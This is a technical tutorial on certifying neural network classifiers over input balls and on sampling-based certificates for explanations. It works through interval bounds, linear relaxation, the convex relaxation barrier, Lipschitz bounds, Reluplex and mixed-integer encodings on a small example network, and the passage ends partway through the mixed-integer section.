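# Certifying neural networks over input balls, and how this differs from sampling-based guarantees for explanations

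## What does it mean to certify a network over an input ball?

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a statement about how the network behaves on a whole region of inputs, together with a justification for that statement. Usually the network is an image classifier, the region contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the certificate states that the network puts all of these images in the same class. Certificates address the problem of adversarial examples, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as inputs that the classifier gets wrong even though they are close enough to an original image to look like it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from the observation that modern classifiers remain sensitive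 to small perturbations.

Someone who has a network's weights can sometimes prove a statement about a whole region of inputs. If they can only submit inputs and read outputs, they have to rely on samples, which generally support a weaker, statistical statement. The same difference applies to more recent work that certifies explanations of a network's output instead of the output itself.

### The network, the ball and the margin

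A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes the output of layer i as z_i = σ(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i), where W_i is the layer's weight matrix, b_i is its bias vector, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, σ replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer usually omits σ and gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

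The network predicts some class c at the original input. At any input x, the margin is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin is positive, the network still predicts c at x.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show most of what follows:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Class A always scores 2.5 and class B scores h1 + h2, so the margin of class A is m = 2.5 − h1 − h2. At the input (0, 0), both hidden units are zero, so the margin is 2.5 and the network predicts A.

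The region is an input ball with centre x0 and half-width w. It contains every input whose coordinates are each within w of the corresponding coordinate of x0. This is an l-infinity ball, because the l-infinity norm of a vector is its largest absolute coordinate. It is a square in two dimensions and a hypercube in general. Other norms give other shapes, but Liu and colleagues note that the l-infinity norm is a common choice because it makes the region a set of linear constraints. The half-width is small for images. Athalye and colleagues tested several defences at 0.031 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is about 8 brightness steps out of 256.

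With these pieces the certification problem takes one line:

the minimum of m(x), over all x in the ball, is greater than 0.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, formulates certification as this minimisation, but uses the margin of the image's true label instead of the predicted class. A certificate for the true label also establishes that the network classifies the original image correctly, whereas one for the predicted class establishes only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball, and that answer may be wrong. The two certificates coincide when the prediction is correct.

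Verification software can handle margins without special features. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds a linear layer to the end of the network to compute the differences between scores, and the software then has to show that all outputs of the enlarged network are positive. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F can be any supported composition of functions and need not be a margin.

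For the small network, algebra gives the minimum exactly. Since ReLU(a) = (a + |a|)/2, the two hidden units add up to

h1 + h2 = x1 + (|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|)/2 = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|).

On the ball with centre (0, 0) and half-width 1, neither term can exceed 1, and both reach 1 when x1 = 1. The largest sum is therefore 2, and the true minimum of the margin is 0.5, attained along the entire right-hand edge of the square. Because this minimum is positive, the prediction is the same everywhere on the ball. For a general half-width w, the minimum is 2.5 − 2w, so the prediction doesn't change on the ball for any w below 1.25.

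### Why a failed attack proves nothing

One way to test a network is to attack it by searching the ball for an input with a margin of zero or less. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a point in the ball, takes a step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, moves back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. The search is often run from many random starting points. If it succeeds, the input it finds is a counterexample, so the network can't be certified over that ball.

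A failed search for a counterexample produces only a list of points with positive margins. Suppose a search on the small network tries (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), and finds margins of 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The minimum over the ball is then at most 1.5, but these values don't rule out a minimum of −3. Each evaluation gives an upper bound on the minimum, whereas certification requires a lower bound. De Palma's comparison of the two training methods involves the same difference, since an attack underestimates the worst case while a verifier's bound overestimates it.

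If we can prove that the margin is at least L everywhere in the ball, and L is positive, then the prediction is the same throughout the ball. This lower bound L doesn't have to be the exact minimum. For the small network, any L above 0 and up to 0.5 is enough. A lower bound of −1 is also valid, but it doesn't show whether the prediction changes.

The distinction matters in practice because many defences that seemed robust when published proved less so under stronger attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, whose designers had argued that they were robust against attackers who know the network. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.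 In 2020 Croce and Hein combined four complementary attacks into a package called AutoAttack and ran it on 49 published defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported for all but one defence, and by more than 30 percentage points for eight of them.

The gap between attacks has since narrowed but has not closed. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for robustly trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a half-width of 4/255. One network classifies 48.4% of the images correctly under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack found counterexamples for at least 60 images where PGD found none.

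Even a strong attack can miss counterexamples inside the ball, so its failure to find one does not certify the network. For the benchmark *SoundnessBench* (2024), Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs inside the ball and to behave robustly elsewhere. They then attacked each network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps for PGD, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that every attack missed. The input spaces had at most 75 dimensions. In the two networks where the team measured it, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly, in balls with half-widths of 0.5 and 0.2. Because the team planted these counterexamples deliberately, the results don't show how often ordinary networks contain such small misclassified regions.

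### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region and a property and returns one of three answers: proved, disproved with a counterexample, or unknown. It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample.

Definitions of soundness and completeness differ slightly in the literature. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts a false counterexample as a failure of soundness, whereas Liu and colleagues count a wrong verdict of "violated" as a failure of completeness. This difference matters little, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it once, except that rounding errors can interfere when the margin is almost exactly zero. A claim of proof can't be checked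 this quickly. The rules of the annual verification competition reflect this. In their report on *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree, the organisers require the tool that reports a violation to provide its counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

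An incomplete verifier can be sound. It computes a loose lower bound on the true minimum, which takes less computation than finding the minimum itself, and returns "unknown" when the bound is negative. That answer is not evidence against the network. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that, for certificates in general, a refusal to certify does not imply that an adversarial example exists. A complete verifier avoids such refusals only when it has time to finish. Each problem in the competition has a time limit, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) observes that, despite considerable progress, hard properties often still cannot be verified within reasonable budgets.

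Guaranteed lower bounds have to come from somewhere, and in this family of methods they come from the weights. The basic technique is bound propagation, which carries guaranteed lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. Where the result is inconclusive, branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one until all are decided. Both require white-box access, meaning knowledge of the network's architecture and weights. Query-only access is the power to submit inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. A customer who uses a model through a company's programming interface has only that. (Writers on attacks use "white-box" for what the attacker knows. In what follows it describes what the person issuing the certificate knows.)

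### The violating fraction and confidence

With only query access to a network, one can still estimate the violating fraction, which is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution over the ball breaks the property. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), proposed it as a measure of robustness in its own right. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, and a formal proof would take too much computation, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. A probability of failure helps more with that decision than a yes-or-no verdict.

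Widening the small network's input ball to a half-width of 1.3 lowers the minimum margin to −0.1. The violating inputs form a thin strip along the right-hand edge. This strip has a probability of about 2% under the uniform distribution. A different distribution over the same square would give a different figure, so a violating fraction is meaningful only for a specified distribution.

Webb and colleagues equate a violating fraction of exactly zero with classical verification, which is almost right. At a half-width of exactly 1.25, the small network's margin is zero along the edge and positive everywhere else. The edge has no area, so the violating fraction is zero even though the margin is not positive on the whole ball. This exception is harmless because a continuous margin that is negative anywhere in the ball is negative on a set of positive volume. In practice, however, samples cannot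 distinguish a fraction of zero from a very small one.

We can't observe the violating fraction directly, so a claim about it needs a confidence level as well as a bound. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for checking compiled networks by sampling, illustrates why. If the true violating fraction is 1%, then 100 independent draws contain no violation with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the 2% strip above, the probability is about 14%. Finding no violations in 100 draws is therefore weak evidence that the fraction is below either value. The method accepts only when the samples support the claim that the fraction is at most a chosen tolerance, and it keeps the probability of a false acceptance below a chosen limit. Confidence is one minus that limit, and it describes the probability, over the random draw of samples, that the method does not make a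 false claim.

The tolerance allows some of the ball to violate the property. The confidence accounts for the randomness of sampling. It describes how the procedure would perform over many runs, and Li and colleagues stress that it is not the probability that a particular verdict is correct. Control engineers use the same two numbers when they check learned safety functions on simulated trajectories. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) contrasts this guarantee, which bounds the violation rate, with deterministic certificates that cover the worst case.

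Whether a small violating fraction is good enough depends on who chooses the inputs. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) separates three questions: whether the property holds, how easily an attacker can find a violation if it does not, and how often an average user will encounter one. The violating fraction addresses the third, provided the distribution resembles what users submit. An attacker does not draw inputs at random, so confining violations to a strip with a probability of one in a million may offer no protection.

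### Explanations and their trust regions

A local explanation is a simple function or set of features that accounts for a model's output near one input. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain a prediction, LIME creates many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear function with a limited number of features to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The explanation is the set of fitted weights, which indicate how much each feature counted for or against the prediction. The linear function is a surrogate for the model near the input, and LIME can fit it without access to the model's own weights.

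Ribeiro and colleagues ask that an explanation be locally faithful, meaning it must correspond to how the model behaves near the input. They fit a surrogate by minimising a weighted average of squared errors over the samples. That average can be small even if the surrogate is badly wrong at some nearby point, and a user cannot learn from the fit alone how far from the original input the explanation still applies.

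Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, turn that last gap into a certification problem. Let g be the model's output as a single number and e the explanation computed for x0, applied to other inputs. Fidelity at x is 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|, which equals 1 where the two agree. For a threshold θ the task is to find the largest half-width w such that

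the minimum of 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|, over all x in the ball, is at least θ.

The ball on which this holds is the explanation's trust region. A user can reuse the explanation for neighbouring inputs inside this region, and the region's size gives one way to compare explanation methods. Dhurandhar and colleagues assume query-only access to the model and search for the region with a procedure called Ecertify.

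Certifying a trust region has the same form as certifying robustness, with fidelity replacing the margin and a threshold θ replacing zero. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that robustness is the special case in which the explanation is constant. To see this, let g be 1 wherever the model predicts the original class and 0 elsewhere, and let the explanation e be 1 everywhere. Fidelity is then 1 where the prediction is unchanged and 0 where it changes, so for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, a ball is a trust region exactly when it contains no adversarial example.

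An explanation that varies with the input can have a larger trust region than a constant one. For example, when g is the margin of the small network and θ = 0.75, the constant explanation e = 2.5 matches the model at the centre, but its fidelity falls to 1 − 2w somewhere on a ball of half-width w, so its trust region has a half-width of 0.125. The linear explanation e(x) = 2.5 − x1 also matches at the centre, and it captures the downward slope in x1. Its error is max(|x1|, |x2|) and its lowest fidelity on the ball is 1 − w, so its trust region has a half-width of 0.25, twice as large.

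### What is certified, and how strongly

Certificates in this field differ in whether they concern a prediction or an explanation, and in whether they cover every input in the ball or only a share of it.

| | Every input in the ball | A share of the ball, with a confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | The lowest margin is positive. | The margin is positive on, say, 99% of the ball, and the procedure errs with probability at most 0.1%. |
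| **Explanation** | The lowest fidelity reaches the threshold. | Fidelity reaches the threshold on, say, 99% of the ball, and the procedure errs with probability at most 0.1%. |

Most work on predictions with white-box access seeks the kind of statement in the first column, and methods that sample a model they can only query generally produce the kind in the second. But the type of access does not strictly determine the kind of statement. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* uses the weights to reach sound conclusions about probabilities, with no sampling error. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies a white-box verifier to explanations.

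Randomized smoothing also combines certification with sampling. It replaces the model with a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the original model most often gives when random noise is added to the input. Using only queries to the model, it certifies every input in a ball around the given one. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it holds only at a given confidence level because the method estimates the class probabilities from samples. Zargarbashi and colleagues relax the guarantee further to save queries. Their certificate may approve some inputs whose prediction a perturbation has flipped, as long as the expected rate over future inputs stays below a set level. A percentage attached to a certificate can therefore refer to a share of the ball, the confidence in the sampled estimates, or a share of future inputs, and a guarantee about one of these does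 not imply a guarantee about the others.

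## How can a verifier bound the output for every input in the ball?

A verifier that has the weights can find a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball by calculating with ranges instead of single values. It starts from the range of each input coordinate and derives, layer by layer, constraints on the neurons that hold for every input in the ball. Methods differ mainly in how much they record about the relations between neurons.

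### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), records only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rule for an affine layer, which computes Wy + b from incoming values y. If those values lie in intervals with centres μ and radii r, the outputs lie in intervals with

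centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Moving the j-th incoming value by up to r_j moves the i-th output by up to |W_ij| r_j, and in the worst case all these movements point the same way and add up. For ReLU the rule is simpler still. The function never decreases, so the verifier applies it to both ends of the interval, and [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

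Take the small network on the ball with centre (0, 0) and half-width 1. Write z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 for the two sums that enter the hidden units (their pre-activations). Both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so both sums have centre 0 and radius 2. Each sum lies in [−2, 2] and each hidden unit in [0, 2], which gives

m = 2.5 − h1 − h2 ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

The true minimum is 0.5, so this bound is valid but too loose to prove the property.

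The error comes from treating h1 and h2 as independent. The first equals 2 only at the input (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so no input makes both equal 2, but two separate intervals can't rule that out. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses the same two sums to show the effect without any ReLU. Adding them gives 2x1, which lies in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4].

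The excess can grow exponentially with depth, because each layer starts from the previous layer's inflated intervals. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they split a verifier across two graphics processors and replaced some of its tighter intermediate bounds with intervals to reduce communication. The final bounds remained sound, but they changed by up to 5.6 on a benchmark network with four layers of 256 neurons and by up to 792 on one with six such layers.

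Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of looseness in interval bounds without extra computation. Suppose two classes score 2h and h, with h in [0, 1]. Separate intervals for the two scores allow the first to be 0 while the second is 1, so the lower bound on the margin is −1. If the verifier first subtracts the second class's last-layer weights from the first's, the margin is h, and its lower bound is 0. This works only for the last layer, since a ReLU follows every earlier one.

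### Linear relaxation

A verifier can keep track of how neurons depend on one another by bounding each neuron with linear functions of earlier neurons instead of constants. CROWN, introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and DeepPoly, introduced by Singh, Gehr and colleagues in *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019), do this in essentially the same way for ReLU networks. In DeepPoly, as *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it, each neuron has a numerical lower and upper bound and a linear lower and upper bound.

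Affine layers are already linear, so only the ReLUs need an approximation. Let z be the sum entering a ReLU, h its output, and l and u bounds such that l ≤ z ≤ u on the whole ball. If l ≥ 0, then h = z throughout. If u ≤ 0, then h = 0 throughout. Only when l < 0 < u is the neuron unstable, meaning that the bounds leave open whether it is on or off, and then the verifier traps it between two straight lines:

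αz ≤ h ≤ (u/(u − l)) · (z − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two endpoints of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Because the graph bends upwards, it never rises above that line between the endpoints. The lower line passes through the origin. It gives at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z, so it never rises above the ReLU.

The verifier then works backwards from the output. It writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer and replaces each hidden unit with its lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive, or its upper line if the coefficient is negative. Each replacement can only lower the total, so the result is still a lower bound on the margin. Next it writes each z in terms of the layer before, collects the coefficients, and repeats the replacement using their new signs. Li and colleagues, in their tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN,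 compare this to the backward pass that computes gradients in training, and one pass takes a similar amount of time.

At the input, the verifier holds coefficients a_1, …, a_n and a constant c such that m(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the ball. The minimum of such a function over a hypercube needs no search. Each coordinate can move by w independently of the others, so the worst case is the corner at which every coordinate moves against the sign of its coefficient:

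minimum = a·x0 + c − w(|a_1| + … + |a_n|).

In the small network l = −2 and u = 2 for both hidden units, so the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Both units have a negative coefficient in the margin, and both therefore take the upper line:

m ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z1 + z2)/2 = 0.5 − x1.

The two occurrences of x2 cancel because linear relaxation keeps the relation between them, which intervals lose. The minimum of 0.5 − x1 on the ball is −0.5, which is 1 higher than the interval bound but still too low to certify the ball. For a general half-width w, the lower bound is 2.5 − 4w with intervals and 2.5 − 3w with linear relaxation. Intervals therefore certify balls with w below 0.625, and linear relaxation certifies balls with w below about 0.83. The prediction holds for any w below 1.25.

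A lower bound of −0.5 also doesn't show how far away the true minimum is. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of relaxation methods and adds a search for inputs with a low margin, using an exact reformulation of the network. Here, evaluating the network at (1, 0) gives 0.5, so the minimum lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

The method needs l and u for every unstable neuron to draw the lines. It finds them by treating each neuron as the output and running the same backward pass on the layers before it, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth. For a network with more than 10,000 neurons, Zhang and colleagues obtained a certified bound in about a minute on a single processor core. They find the largest half-width they can certify around an input by repeating the calculation in a binary search.

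The same method works for any operation that linear functions can enclose over a known range. Only the choice of lines is specific to ReLU. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords, which takes about 20% more computation than ReLU. Li and colleagues list suitable bounds for sines and for products of two variables.

### Choosing the lower slopes

The slope α of each lower line can be chosen, and earlier methods used a fixed rule to set it. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, made the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on 100 images per network and found that CROWN certified a larger average half-width. It increased from 0.0082 to 0.0100 on a four-layer network for MNIST, a set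 of handwritten digits, and by 26% on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Minimizing the area is sensible, but it ignores how the rest of the network uses the neuron, so it can give a loose bound. In the small network, the lower lines don't affect the bound on m, because both coefficients are negative, but they do affect the lower bound on class B's score, h1 + h2. CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives the bound z1 + z2 = 2x1, whose minimum is −2. Intervals give 0, which is the true minimum, so linear relaxation is usually much tighter than intervals, but not always. For arbitrary slopes α1 and α2, the bound is −2 times the larger slope, so setting both to 0 recovers the exact answer.

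Alpha-CROWN finds such slopes automatically. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the final lower bound as a function of all the slopes in the network. They compute its gradient, adjust the slopes slightly to raise the bound, clip them to the range from 0 to 1, and repeat. Each additional step requires another full backward pass. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case that takes no gradient steps and sets each slope to 0 or 1 by a rule.

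Alpha-CROWN's optimisation of the slopes cannot make the certificate false. For any slopes between 0 and 1, each lower line never exceeds its ReLU, so the resulting bound never exceeds the true minimum. Stopping the gradient steps early or settling on a poor local optimum only makes the bound looser than it could have been. A PGD attack takes similar steps over inputs, but obtains upper bounds on the minimum.

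### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

A verifier can impose both lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, on each neuron instead of just one, since both inequalities are true. Together with the upper line, they enclose a triangle in the plane of z and h, which is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Minimising the margin subject to all the triangles and affine layers is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

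Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no method in a large family can give a tighter bound than the optimum of this linear program. They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. It applies to intervals, CROWN and DeepPoly, and also to dual methods, which maximise a lower bound instead of minimising the margin, because the best dual bound equals the optimum of the linear program.

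This limit applies to the small network. At the input (1, 0), both sums equal 1, so the true value of each hidden unit is 1, but the triangles allow values up to 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. The linear program therefore returns 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, the same bound as CROWN. The bounds l = −2 and u = 2 are already exact, so changing the slopes or using a better solver cannot improve the result as long as the verifier encloses each ReLU in its own triangle.

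To measure the barrier's effect in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly, including those for the l and u of every neuron. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with those of a linear relaxation that needs less computation and of an exact solver, which sometimes exceeded its limit of one hour per problem. The figures below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

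| Training | Half-width | Error rate in the worst case, from the exact solver | Images not certified, best triangle relaxation | Images not certified, cheap relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On PGD adversarial examples | 0.05 | 6.1% to 11.4% | 23.3% | 33.1% |
| With the relaxation built into the training | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In each of the first two rows, the exact solver proved robustness for at least 11.9% of the test set where the best triangle relaxation could not. The third network is different because its training rewarded tight bounds.

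Salman and colleagues also measured half-widths on ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the largest half-width they could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest one at which PGD found an adversarial example. Some of that gap may exist because PGD missed adversarial examples at smaller half-widths, but the comparison with the exact solver shows that the relaxation accounts for much of it.

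Xu and colleagues report that alpha-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the linear programs verifiers commonly used, in which a fast method computes l and u once and the solver leaves them fixed. The slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers, so tuning the slopes shrinks the triangles. This is consistent with the theorem, because Salman and colleagues' ceiling already uses the tightest l and u that the triangles permit, and alpha-CROWN stays below it. Its practical advantage is speed, since Xu and colleagues report that it is ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

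### Tighter relaxations

The barrier applies to verifiers that relax each ReLU as a function of its own sum z alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by relaxing each ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it, still one neuron at a time. In the small network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. For the same reason, h2 is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so m ≥ 0.5, which is the exact minimum and proves the property. The triangle cannot produce these inequalities because it depends only on the sum x1 + x2, not on the individual inputs. In experiments on standard benchmark networks, a fast propagation method built on such inequalities outperformed the strongest method that the barrier allows.

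Multi-neuron relaxations take the other route and enclose several ReLUs jointly. Separate intervals allow the pair (z1, z2) to lie anywhere in a square with corners at (±2, ±2), but the pairs that actually occur fill only the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which has half the area. On the diamond,

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

Checking this inequality at the four corners is enough, since the left side is convex and the right side is linear. The two separate upper lines add up to (z1 + z2)/2 + 2, so the joint inequality is tighter by 1. Substituting the inputs gives m ≥ 1.5 − x1, whose minimum is again 0.5. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) lists kPoly, an extension of DeepPoly, as a verifier of this type.

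A third option rewrites each ReLU as a quadratic constraint and relaxes the result to a semidefinite program, which also captures interactions within a layer. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter when each layer has only one neuron, though the semidefinite bound is tighter in some other networks.

The small network is a favorable case for joint relaxation because it has only two hidden units, so relaxing both together relaxes the whole network. In a large network, the verifier has to choose which neurons to group. A group of k ReLUs can have up to 2^k on/off patterns, and the joint region must cover all those that occur, so groups have to stay small and the verifier loses the relations between groups. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* observes that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem.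 If a bound is still negative, the remaining option is branch and bound, which splits either the ball or the unstable neurons into cases.

### Certificates from a known rate of change

A quite different certificate follows from a limit on how fast the margin can change. A number K is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, with distances measured in the l-infinity norm, if moving every input coordinate by at most w never changes the margin by more than Kw. Then m(x) ≥ m(x0) − Kw everywhere in the ball, and the prediction holds for every half-width below

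m(x0)/K.

Given K, computing the radius takes one evaluation of the network and one division. The hard part is finding a small K and proving that it holds.

A naive Lipschitz constant K for the network is the product of one constant per layer. An affine layer stretches l-infinity distances by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights, and a ReLU never stretches them. In the small network, both rows of the first layer have absolute sum 2, and the output weights −1 and −1 also have absolute sum 2, so K = 2 × 2 = 4. With a margin of 2.5 at the centre, the certified radius is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. This matches the radius from intervals because both calculations add up absolute weights layer by layer and ignore every cancellation.

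The smallest valid constant is K = 2. When both hidden units are on, the margin is 2.5 − 2x1. When only one is on, the margin changes at a rate of 1 in each of the two inputs. In either case, moving both inputs by w changes the margin by at most 2w. This gives a radius of 1.25, which is exact, while the triangle relaxation gives only 0.83.

The result is that good because the margin falls at its maximum rate all the way from (0, 0) to the nearest change of prediction. This doesn't happen around the input (−3, 0), where both hidden units are off and remain off for some distance. The margin there stays at 2.5 until the half-width exceeds 1.5, and the prediction holds for any half-width below 2.75. The constant 2 still certifies a half-width of only 1.25, and the layer-by-layer constant only 0.625. Multiplying over layers is thus loose for two reasons. The direction that one layer stretches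 most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most, and a constant valid for all inputs doesn't account for which neurons are off near a particular input. In a deep network, the excess from mismatched directions multiplies at every layer.

A local Lipschitz constant, valid only inside the ball, removes the second problem, but the verifier must then bound the gradient over the whole ball. Li and colleagues describe adding the steps of the gradient calculation to the network as extra operations, then propagating linear bounds through the enlarged network as above. Fast-Lip, an earlier method of this kind, certified much smaller balls than CROWN in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Its average certified half-width was 0.0026 on the four-layer MNIST network, against 0.0100 for CROWN, and about 0.0001 on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, against 0.0017. Lipschitz certificates are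 more competitive for networks designed to keep the constant small.

One can also estimate a local Lipschitz constant from gradients at sampled inputs, as the CLEVER score does using extreme value statistics. CLEVER scales to large networks and reflects differences in robustness between them, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it is not a certified bound. If the margin changes faster somewhere between the sampled points, the estimated radius may be too large.

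## How are exact answers obtained, and what do they cost?

Linear relaxation loses precision only at the unstable ReLUs. If the sign of every ReLU's input is known, the margin is a linear function of the network's input and the sign conditions are linear inequalities, so a linear program can find the minimum margin exactly.

The small network has two hidden units, so it has four sign patterns. They give the following results on the ball with centre (0, 0) and half-width 1.

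| z1 = x1 + x2 | z2 = x1 − x2 | Margin m | Minimum in this part of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The four parts cover the ball, so the true minimum is 0.5. The same enumeration works for any ReLU network, which makes exact verification a finite search. But n unstable neurons can have up to 2^n patterns, which is about 2 × 10^90 for n = 300, so practical methods have to settle most patterns without checking each one individually.

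### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. It treats the input z and output h of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z). The procedure first uses ordinary simplex steps to bring all variables within their allowed ranges. It then picks a ReLU where h ≠ ReLU(z) and changes one of the two variables to make them equal. This may push another variable out of range, so the procedure repeats. It splits the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 only after repairing the same ReLU five times.

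The procedure also tightens the ranges of the variables as it runs, which often determines the sign of a ReLU's input without a split. Katz and colleagues frequently found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, all the others were fixed.

The test case for Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit into 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five measurements as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Until then, dedicated verifiers had handled networks with perhaps 20 hidden units.

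One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, in about four and a half days of computation and 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. For another property, it found a counterexample, an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

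Katz and colleagues also certified input balls, and the time this took depended heavily on the half-width. Around one of their five test inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at a half-width of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. They used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that rounding errors could in principle make a proof wrong.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode each unstable ReLU, with bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, by adding one variable a that must be 0 or 1:

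h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which with h ≥ z gives h = z. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. The encoding is therefore exact. Stable ReLUs don't need the variable a.

If a may also take fractional values, the inequalities describe exactly the triangle from the previous section. A solver starts with this relaxation, picks an a with a fractional value, and makes two copies of the problem, one with a set to 0 and the other with a set to 1. It then continues with each copy.

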